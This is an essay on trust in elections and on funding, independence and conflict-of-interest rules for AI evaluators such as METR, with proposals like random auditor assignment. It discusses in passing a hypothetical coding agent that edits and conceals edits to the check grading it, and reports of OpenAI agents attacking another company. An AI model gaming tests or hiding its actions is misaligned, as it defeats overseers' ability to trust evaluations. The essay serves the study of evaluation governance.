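In *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues showed people one of four things just before the 2024 presidential election: an official video on election security, a video of Trump alleging voter fraud, the official video followed by Trump's, or an unrelated video. The official video raised trust, even when Trump's immediately followed it, and Trump's video alone lowered trust. A week later, the researchers found no effect of any of the videos.

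Stagnaro and colleagues tested a much more demanding treatment. In the four days before the same election, they recruited 871 conservative Republicans and assigned some of them to a course of about 24 short modules on elections. The course covered topics such as who handles ballots and whether non-citizens vote, and it refuted false claims by both Democrats and Republicans. Participants could ask an AI tutor questions, and they earned bonuses for correct quiz answers but not for changing their opinions. The control group took a similar course on the three branches of government.

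The election course raised belief in the integrity of American elections by 9.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 14.7 points among people who started below the midpoint. It raised belief in the integrity of the 2020 election by 10.9 points. Two weeks later, after Trump won, the gains in the full sample were 3.6 points for elections in general and 3.4 for 2020, about a third of their original size. These later estimates are cautious because Stagnaro and colleagues assumed that everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their old opinion.

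The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The gain of 0.12 points that Gaudette and colleagues found on a scale from 1 to 4 equals 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If two-thirds of it faded, just over 1 point would be left, which a survey could easily miss. So the effects of a short video and a long course might fade at the same rate, but only the course's effect would start large enough for researchers to detect what remained.

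Active learning could also matter. Participants who did better in the final test on elections had changed their minds more, but they may have studied harder because they were already open to persuasion. Cao and Athey, who also used a quiz with a reward, report signs that their effect lasted a month. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign similar people to short and long treatments, with and without quizzes, and question them again on the same dates.

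Stagnaro and colleagues' participants had also agreed to take a long paid course, which most Republicans would probably not do. Their side won the election before the follow-up, which may have seemed to confirm what they had learned. Nobody knows whether the gains would have lasted if their side had lost.

### Disagreement about the rules

People can also distrust an election because they object to how the state runs it. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, most voters expected the elections to go well, but the parties disagreed about whether there were enough safeguards against non-citizens voting and whether every eligible citizen would be able to vote, as Van Green (2026) reported in *Broad Public Confidence in Elections in the U.S.*

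States' election rules have come to match their politics. In 1996, how easy a state's rules made voting was almost uncorrelated with which party its voters now favour. By 2024 the correlation was about 0.7. In 2008, Republicans' average agreement with the rules in Republican-leaning states was 2 percentage points higher than their agreement with the rules in Democratic-leaning states. In 2024 it was 31 points higher.

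People tend to trust their state's count more when its voting rules match their preferences. Republicans whose state follows their preferences on photo identification, same-day registration, automatic registration and voting entirely by mail are about 15 points more likely to trust its count than Republicans whose state follows none of those preferences. The difference is 21 points for people who favour neither party and 5 for Democrats. Winning matters more than these rules do for Republicans, who are 32 points more likely to trust the count if their presidential candidate carried the state. In general, using a rule that people oppose seems to reduce their trust more than using one they support can increase it.

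An experiment with 15,000 people in the month before the 2024 election gives more direct evidence. Each person rated how accurate the count was likely to be in five imaginary elections with different rules. Requiring photo identification raised confidence among Republicans, Democrats and people who favoured neither party, and holding the election entirely by mail lowered it in all three groups. The descriptions included little besides the rules, so the effects are probably smaller in real elections, where people also hear what politicians think of the rules.

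None of this shows that photo identification makes a count more accurate, and many Democrats worry that strict requirements keep eligible people from voting. A rule can reassure voters and still be useless or harmful. But when two methods are equally sound, there is a good case for choosing the one both parties already accept.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The same reasoning supports letting a politically mixed panel decide what counts as failure in an AI test. If there is an equally good alternative, the panel could avoid any definition that one side strongly opposes. It should choose the definition before the test, when nobody knows which company or party the result will embarrass.

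The experiments also suggest explaining a few specific safeguards instead of listing dozens, and repeating the explanation, because the effect of one message fades quickly. Messages tend to raise trust only in the place or body they describe, so a campaign about METR's methods would probably do little for trust in CAISI.

AI evaluators lack some advantages that election officials have. Most voters have been inside a polling place, and some know the people who work there. When Gaudette and colleagues asked a national sample whom they trusted to judge whether elections are fair, 50% chose state and local election officials and only 17% chose their own party's leaders. AI evaluators have no local branches, and few people will meet one. Elections also give each party a victory every few years, which restores some of its supporters' trust. An evaluator can't promise each party regular good results,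 because the results of honest tests might be embarrassing for the same party for a decade.

Observers from both parties may be easier to copy. Most people would learn nothing from watching an AI test on a screen, but each party could nominate technical experts who signed confidentiality agreements. These experts could confirm that the evaluator had fixed its grading rules in advance and reported every run. They could also read a random sample of transcripts. If the evaluator had wrongly graded 50 of the 500 runs in the coding agent example, a random sample of 50 transcripts would have more than a 99% chance of including at least one of the mistakes. This only works if the observers agree on what counts as cheating, which is another reason to settle the definition first.

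A full recount is harder, both because few outsiders can get access to the model and because the results of an AI test would differ from one run to the next, while paper ballots stay the same. An agent that cheats 12% of the time on average could easily cheat in 10% of one set of 500 runs and 14% of another. A company or party that disliked the first result could present the second as proof that the evaluator was incompetent. As with Arizona's slow count, the evaluator would do better to explain before the first test how much the results are likely to vary.

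## Who should pay for AI evaluation?

AI companies run most of the published evaluations of their own models, so they also pay for most of them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, published in 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves an average of about two outside evaluations per card. The same few outside organisations appeared in different developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they were helping to evaluate.

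The outside evaluators' funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was more concentrated than chance would explain. Few foundations cared about the subject until recently, so the concentration need not have been planned. The study could map only what evaluators and funders disclose, and companies decide what goes into a system card. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark the same weight as a long investigation. The figures therefore show how little outside testing companies report when they release a model, but are a weaker measure of how much that testing matters.

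### How METR pays its bills

METR takes no money from AI companies. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. Its listed funders also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors interested in AI risk.

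It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. The published rule used to sound narrower. In March 2026 METR described it as covering AI companies, their executives and people METR works with on major risk decisions, while adding that in practice it was usually stricter. That description appeared in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that is central to the dispute described below.)

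METR's rule, which would keep out direct gifts from Anthropic employees, will probably become expensive. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price set for the company's stock market debut in November (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many other employees can sell or donate most of their shares from next spring. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's current safety policy, has written that these employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company. As worded, METR's rule doesn't obviously cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers later choose to support METR.

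Other groups have decided differently. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits, raised $7.5 million, partly from AI company employees. The Decoder quoted AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, as saying that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. His argument is reasonable, because an unhappy insider may want tougher audits than any foundation does, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a donor is unhappy with the company or a satisfied shareholder.

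METR still depends on AI companies for access it can't buy. They give it large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they meter model use. METR could pay for tokens on released models, but only the developer can let it test an unreleased one. Refusing company money doesn't address the argument in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

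METR could easily improve its disclosure. Its donor list gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether a foundation supplied half the budget or a hundredth. Epoch AI publishes amounts for many of its grants, and certified fact-checkers have to name their larger funders.

### What the donors own

Two days after Amodei suggested METR as an embedded evaluator, Bass (2026) posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He wrote that Dustin Moskovitz had put his Anthropic stock into his foundation, Good Ventures. By his figures, the stock had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He argued that Good Ventures was the main funder of the network around METR, so METR couldn't harm Anthropic without endangering its own funding and was in effect paid by Anthropic.

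Some of this is right. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and a non-voting observer on its board, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine's (2026) *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025, but their spokesman declined to say which nonprofit, so he did not confirm that it was Good Ventures. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* describes Good Ventures as having no staff of its own and working closely with Coefficient Giving, which the couple co-founded. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away.

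The link to METR is the weakest. METR's list doesn't include Good Ventures or Coefficient, but it ends with "many others", so either may still have given money. The charge fits Redwood Research better, since Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. But Redwood's best-known investigation this year was of OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. A donor who profits from Anthropic's success would have a reason to want it to be harsh, so OpenAI's supporters could complain too.

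METR has a more direct link to Anthropic through donors that it does name. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR credits, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Either man may have sold or given away his shares since. METR could ask its largest donors what they hold in AI companies and publish the answers.

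Moskovitz and Tuna gave up the stake so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling it, and Moskovitz says that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith: "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." These replies address concerns about personal profit better than concerns about dependence, because a charity that holds Anthropic stock has more to give away when the price rises. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what investors think those companies are worth.

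An evaluator has a real conflict of interest when its donor holds shares in the company it evaluates, but a much weaker one than if it had a contract with the company, unless the donor deliberately punishes it. Suppose a foundation has all its money in Anthropic stock and gives an evaluator $10 million a year. If the evaluator publishes a finding that lowers the share price by 10%, and the foundation cuts all its grants by the same proportion, the evaluator loses $1 million a year. If Anthropic were paying the $10 million itself, the evaluator could lose all of it.

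Donors can also influence a field by choosing whom to fund, without punishing anyone. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Groups that don't get grants often make this kind of complaint, and Coefficient may simply have thought its money would do more elsewhere. But in October 2025 Coefficient itself acknowledged that it held a large share of AI safety philanthropy and asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

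The academic version of the criticism is broader. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the money and staff connecting AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism, and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind September's open letter. Bak-Coleman concludes that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He used AI extensively to build the map, says it is incomplete, and asks readers to report errors. He allows for exceptions such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

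Bak-Coleman expected to hear that some donors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees had sold theirs, but he argued that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. He asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". The comparison is a little unfair to METR, which turns down company money. But he also applied METR's own test for staff conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Many probably would have less trust, at least until they saw the amounts.

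Selling the shares wouldn't satisfy a Republican who objects to the donors themselves, since Moskovitz is one of the largest donors to the Democratic Party. An evaluator can be financially independent of every AI company and still rely on money from one political camp.

### When the company chooses its own judge

Credit rating agencies are the usual example of the danger in letting the party being judged pay. Firms such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors used to buy these grades, but from around 1970 the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. A bank that disliked one agency's view could go to another, so an agency with stricter standards could expect to lose customers. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks packaged risky home loans into securities, and the agencies gave many of them the top grade. A large share of these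 later turned out to be junk. Fees don't explain the whole failure, because the agencies also had poor models of the housing market.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

AI evaluation already has similar arrangements. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though it said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that one evaluation contract hardly affects its income, but it also has a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude,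 which is uncomfortably close to Andersen's position. A new Illinois law also has developers hire their own auditors. It requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

The best evidence that another system can work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to report on their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there. It covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. In the control group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

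- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had independent agencies check the auditors' reports at random.
- In the second year, they paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution even though the limits hadn't changed, so more honest reports seem to have been enough to bring about the reduction.

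Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment can't show how much central payment would achieve alone. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of a second inspection might do less work. Pollution is also easier to check than AI behaviour, since a second inspector can measure the same chimney, while two AI evaluators could disagree in good faith about whether an agent cheated. The experiment was about accuracy, so it gives good reason to think assigned auditors would be more trustworthy, but not that Republicans and Democrats would both trust them.

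### Who could stop the money?

Every way of funding AI evaluation lets someone stop paying after an unwelcome finding, and each would draw political objections from someone. The objections in the table are guesses based on the disputes of 2026.

| Who pays | Who could withdraw the money | Who would probably object most |
|---|---|---|
| The tested company | The company, by hiring someone else next time | Critics of corporate power, mostly on the left |
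| Philanthropists | A few large donors | The party those donors oppose, at present the Republicans |
| A pooled industry fund | The companies together, or any one of them if contributions are voluntary | Critics of industry self-regulation, mostly on the left |
| A levy set by law | Congress, by changing the law | AI companies and conservatives who oppose new regulation |
| A yearly public appropriation | Congress, or a president who withholds the money | Whichever party is out of power |
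| Many small donors | No single person, but many could leave at once | The party whose supporters give less |

Philanthropy is the least predictable of these. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and it lived off its savings. It received the $36 million grant in 2025. Nobody has shown that one of its findings caused the drop, but an organisation whose income can vary this much has good reason to keep its largest donor happy.

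Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each leading AI company would give 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. For companies investing between $19 billion and $100 billion, that is about $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators, pay them and move them between companies after a set period. It would also give evaluators a protected way to report interference. No company could then dismiss an evaluator for embarrassing it. But all the companies would benefit from lenient tests, and they could put pressure on the fund together, more easily if contributions were voluntary.

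If a levy is compulsory, AI companies can't threaten to stop funding the evaluator that tests them. Listed American companies already pay one for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect auditors. The board's funding doesn't depend on a yearly vote, but House Republicans tried to abolish the board in 2025 through their version of the One Big Beautiful Bill and transfer its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. The provision failed under the Senate's budget rules. A hostile majority can therefore still close an evaluator funded by a levy.

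In 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, argued that the federal government should supply or fund some of the resources that independent evaluations need. But whoever controls the money may also want to control the findings. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI (now officially CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Philanthropy sometimes supports public evaluation too. Founders Pledge, which advises wealthy donors, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to strengthen government testing of AI models and help it last.

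Small donations would keep an evaluator from depending on any single donor. If it needed $20 million a year and the average supporter gave $100, it would have 200,000 supporters. But people rarely donate to a testing laboratory because it is impartial. They give because something has frightened or angered them, and an evaluator that relied on them would be tempted to keep them frightened. If most of them came from one party, the evaluator would be independent of the companies but would still have to please a political camp.

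Evaluators that continue to rely on philanthropy could cap each donor's contribution at perhaps 10% of the evaluator's income and seek large donors associated with both parties. Although neither step would make their tests more accurate, the cap would mean that no single donor could shut them down by withdrawing, and the mix of donors would make it harder to use one donor's politics as evidence of bias.

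### A clearinghouse to assign the evaluators

The most developed American proposal tries to combine private evaluators with the neutral assignment that Gujarat used. In Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. They would therefore leave the testing to private firms and have the government oversee those firms. The plan has four parts:

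1. The government sets up a clearinghouse with direct oversight of the firms that audit AI.
2. The clearinghouse accredits auditors that meet minimum standards.
3. AI companies that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors and help new ones enter the market.
4. The clearinghouse decides which auditor examines which company.

The fourth part, random assignment, does the most for independence. If one of three accredited auditors is lenient, a company that chooses its own auditor can pick that one every time, while random assignment would give it that auditor one time in three. The lenient auditor would also lose its main reason to be lenient, since pleasing a company would no longer bring in work. Gujarat's results suggest adding random checks, for instance by having a second auditor repeat a tenth of the tests.

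Assigning auditors only works if several can do the same job, however, and AI evaluation doesn't have many. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, which often concentrate on particular risks. If only one can test for a given danger, the clearinghouse has no choice of auditor. The fees could eventually attract more evaluators, but new firms would need access to models before they could become good at testing them.

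The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness, because a company that expects bad results can stay out unless its customers, insurers or the law give it a reason to join. Every plant in the Gujarat experiment already had to be audited, so the researchers could change the auditors' incentives without persuading plants to accept an audit. Illinois's law would oblige companies to take part if the state let a clearinghouse choose the auditor.

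The clearinghouse also wouldn't remove the problem of partisan influence that Garcia and Siegel Singh begin with. Whoever runs it decides which evaluators to accredit, so an administration that disliked METR could exclude it without touching its funding. Republicans would have the same worry about a Democratic administration. The clearinghouse would protect evaluators from the companies, but it would need separate protection from the president, such as a governing board that neither party could fill alone.

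The basic idea has had support from both parties before. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan by Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain securities so that banks couldn't pick the agency that would rate them highest. The final law ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board.

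## Who should work for an AI evaluator, and which ties must they give up?

Even if a clearinghouse assigned evaluators at random, the one it sent to Anthropic might employ former Anthropic employees. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them learned at the companies that build those models or at nonprofits with links to effective altruism. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone with that background would have fewer embarrassing ties but would probably miss more problems.

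AI companies and safety officials defend the overlap with much the same argument. Curi reported that they say the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging what models can do. METR also recruits elsewhere, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions new researchers from top doctoral programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a nonprofit. But a new graduate is unlikely to know which safeguards a company's engineers routinely bypass, and an embedded evaluator needs that kind of knowledge.

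### The complaints about METR

In September 2026 Curi reported two personal links between METR's work and the companies it examines. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to an AI safety specialist who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that the board appointment came after the investigation had ended, which is a good answer to the charge that someone was investigating a spouse's organisation. The findings also did little to favour OpenAI, since they described hundreds of its agents attacking another company.

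Social ties are harder to put dates on. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that an accountant would have to withdraw from an audit if they, or the managers who control their career, had such ties. METR has about 35 employees, so if everyone with a friend at Anthropic withdrew, there might be too few people left to assess the company. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which seems worth doing.

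The complaint about effective altruism is partly that its followers share an outlook. Many of them think AI could threaten humanity's survival, and some have gone to work for AI companies, charities and evaluators. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the movement's own forum, describes a loop in which followers who grew rich at companies such as Anthropic now fund organisations that oversee those companies. METR's ban on gifts from these employees keeps it out of the most direct version of this loop, but people also move between AI companies, funders and evaluators. Bak-Coleman gives the example of the head of Guidelight, an evaluation group, who previously advised OpenAI, held a fellowship at a Georgetown University research centre and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy.

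*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the Foundation for Freedom Online, criticises AI evaluators from the right. The group, which campaigns against online censorship, compares them to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation, some of whom have since moved into AI safety. It calls both a partisan class of "ostensibly neutral experts" and objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders. A view on immigration has no obvious bearing on whether a coding agent tampered with a test, but conservative readers can infer from it which side the chief executive is probably on, and people who can't check a finding will use whatever clues they have.

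These complaints predict different errors. An evaluator who has friends at Anthropic, or hopes to work there, would probably be too lenient with it, while one who expects AI to end in catastrophe would probably be too harsh on every company. So if METR reports that a model seldom deceives anyone, critics of corporate power can attribute the finding to friendship, and if it reports that the model often does, the White House can attribute it to doom-mongering. The remedies also differ. Someone with a friend at a company can withdraw from assessing it, but when the whole office shares a belief, the only remedy is to involve people who don't share it.

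### What METR and the Forum require

METR aims to remove conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Under its policy, staff write down full details of any potential conflict and how the people involved contributed to the assessment. They then ask how a reasonable outsider would react. Bak-Coleman applied the same test to the whole field.

The exercise is sensible, but METR's staff have to imagine the reasonable outsider, and someone who works at Constellation may find friendships with lab employees more normal than most Americans would. METR could instead show the details to a few outsiders with different politics and ask them. Apollo Research has a firmer rule about money. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone Apollo considers to have a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's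 evaluation. However, Apollo generally charges the companies it evaluates.

The nearest thing to a common rulebook is AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. As Transluce's *Governance* page explains, Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. METR staff also contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). So, as with fact-checkers, the people bound by the rules helped to write them. AEF-1 also covers access and transparency, but its main checks on independence are these:

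- **Control:** the developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Ownership:** the evaluator must disclose relevant equity stakes, including any that a competitor of the developer holds in it.
- **Employment:** the evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.
- **Other conflicts:** the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.

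Only the rule on control forbids anything outright. For embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter also rules out other significant business with the company and any reward that depends on the findings.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman published his map of the field in November 2026, people involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complained that the standard runs to about 19 pages and ignores the large research literature on conflicts of interest, and he listed what its checks would miss.

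The checklist covers only people who work for a company at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left last week can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR and is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI but doesn't mention the move in its checklist. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

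American auditing rules take a different approach, which might suit AI better. Someone who joins an audit firm from one of its clients may not help audit any period in which they worked for that client. This stops people from judging their own work but still lets the firm use what they know. Under a similar rule, a former OpenAI employee could assess models that OpenAI built after they left, provided they had sold their shares.

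**Pending job offers.** The most uncomfortable case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared two weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut. The checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment, but Bak-Coleman points out that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites the report's disclosure section for this, so METR had told readers more than the checklist required.

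An accountant in that position would have had to do more than disclose it. American professional rules require auditors who are discussing a job with a client to tell their firm and leave the audit until the talks end or they turn the job down. Members of an audit team must also generally wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client. An evaluator could copy the rule on job talks, because replacing one person for a few weeks is much easier than refusing to hire anyone from an AI company.

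AEF-1 bans a model's developer from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly ban the developer's rivals from doing so. For example, Goodfire is embedding researchers at OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

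Someone with financial ties to a rival of the company being evaluated has a reason to be too harsh, which readers may overlook because they are watching for leniency. Financial auditors' rules are little help because they focus on ties to the company under audit. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a better rule for their guideline panels. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug or device can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI evaluator could likewise let such a person explain the technical evidence but not decide the conclusions.

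**Family ties.** Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to start an evaluator, and then assesses the company. No specific prompt in the checklist covers this situation. The employment question covers only the evaluation's own staff, so the answer wouldn't include a spouse's seat on a board. The general duty to disclose might cover both cases, but the evaluator decides what is relevant.

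Under auditing rules, an auditor's spouse and dependants may not own shares in the client, and a parent, sibling or adult child in a senior accounting job there also compromises the auditor's independence. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) required staff who investigated grants to disclose family members, romantic partners and close friends whose interests overlapped with their work. Publishing these disclosures would be an unreasonable invasion of privacy, but an evaluator could keep them internal and report only that, for example, two people had stepped aside because of family ties.

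An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* describes evaluators as the companies' subordinates for this reason. Declarations by individual staff can't solve this, because everyone in the organisation has the same reason to stay on good terms with the company. The Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate and calls for funding that would continue if they did. It concedes that far more work is necessary.

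Auditors also depend on clients who can dismiss them, but a listed American company that changes auditors must announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. The old auditor must then state whether it agrees with the company's account. AI companies could promise to follow the same procedure whenever they end an evaluator's access.

Medical journals mostly ask authors to disclose their ties, while auditors often have to give theirs up. Universities usually fall in between. MIT (2025), for example, tells its researchers that some conflicts must be eliminated but that the university can often manage the rest. AEF-1 is closer to the journals' approach. But a test inside a private company is more like an audit, because readers have to take most of it on trust. The journals' approach would be reasonable if outsiders could repeat the evaluation, as they sometimes can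 with a medical trial.

### Whether disclosure improves conduct

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects the person who discloses it. Volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advisers who had inspected it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. The volunteers learned of the incentive for high guesses in only some cases.

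| What earned the adviser more money | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| A high guess, without disclosure | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high guess, with disclosure | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Volunteers became more sceptical, guessing $6 below the advice instead of $3, but the advisers had raised their advice by $4, which more than cancelled this out. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected, and that giving a warning made them feel freer to mislead.

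Professional evaluators face more restraints than the volunteers in the coin-jar experiment, such as colleagues who read the same transcripts and a reputation to protect. But the experiment still gives reason to doubt that a conflict of interest is harmless once everyone knows about it.

Disclosure can work better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with their clients' interests. Advisers who would have to disclose the incentive were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved. This suggests that an AI evaluator should announce its disclosure rules before assigning staff, while they can still sell shares, postpone job talks or ask for a different project.

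Disclosing a tie usually lowers trust, at least among experts. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and in who had paid for them. Doctors had less confidence in a trial if a drug company had funded it, and were less willing to prescribe the drug, even when the trial was rigorous. An evaluator that discloses its ties may therefore look worse than one that hides them. METR's critics took much of their evidence from METR's own disclosures, which does little to encourage other evaluators to be as open. A common standard would help by requiring every evaluator to answer the same specific questions.

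### Professionals who keep their politics private

Rules about ties to companies don't address political views that staff share. An evaluator could handle those as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does, by hiring for skill, forbidding staff to campaign or donate to politicians, and never recommending a policy. It could then hire the best testers available, whatever their politics. CBO's findings against Democratic presidents suggest that a mostly Democratic staff can still produce numbers that hurt Democrats.

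Trust across party lines usually fails when somebody finds out what the staff privately think. Critics of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) used voter registration records to find this out. An AI evaluator's critics would have an easier job, because many people in AI safety have spent years writing under their own names on effective altruist forums. A rule adopted now could stop staff from adding to those posts, particularly on subjects they are testing, but it can't make the existing ones private.

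### Panels balanced by party

An evaluator that puts Republicans and Democrats on the same panel makes their politics public and tries to use their disagreement. Some of the best evidence that this affects decisions as well as appearances comes from American judges. Cross and Tiller (1998), in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, studied three-judge panels of the federal appeals court in Washington. When legal doctrine required deference to a government agency but the majority's politics favoured the opposite result, panels with one judge from the other party followed the doctrine nearly twice as often as panels from a single party. Cross and Tiller attribute the difference to a lone opponent's ability to expose a majority that ignores the law.

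That suggests an evaluator may not need equal numbers, since one capable conservative who reads the transcripts and can publish a dissent might discourage a liberal majority from stretching a definition. Equal numbers can also prevent decisions. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, needs four votes to act, but no party may hold more than three of its six seats, and it has often deadlocked on important cases. If an AI evaluator worked this way, its findings on the most disputed questions might never be published.

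Choosing people for their party also tends to attract party loyalists. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* warns that a perfectly balanced head count can crowd out independent thinkers. The company prefers experts whose public reputations would suffer if they gave in to pressure, but famous people can be partisan too, and few of them can read an agent's logs.

### Opponents who design the test together

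In an adversarial collaboration, a term popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, researchers who disagree design a study together. They write down in advance what each expects, agree on which results would count against each view, and often appoint a neutral person to settle arguments.

For the coding agent test, an evaluator might pair a researcher who thinks models routinely deceive their users with a sceptic who thinks such tests are designed to trap models. They would first have to decide whether it counts as cheating when an agent edits the check and admits doing so. Suppose they agree to count only concealed edits, and the researcher predicts a rate above 10% while the sceptic predicts one below 2%. A third person then runs the task 500 times. If the agent conceals its edits in 20 runs, the rate is 4% and both predictions are wrong. Since both signed the definition, neither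 can easily blame it for the result.

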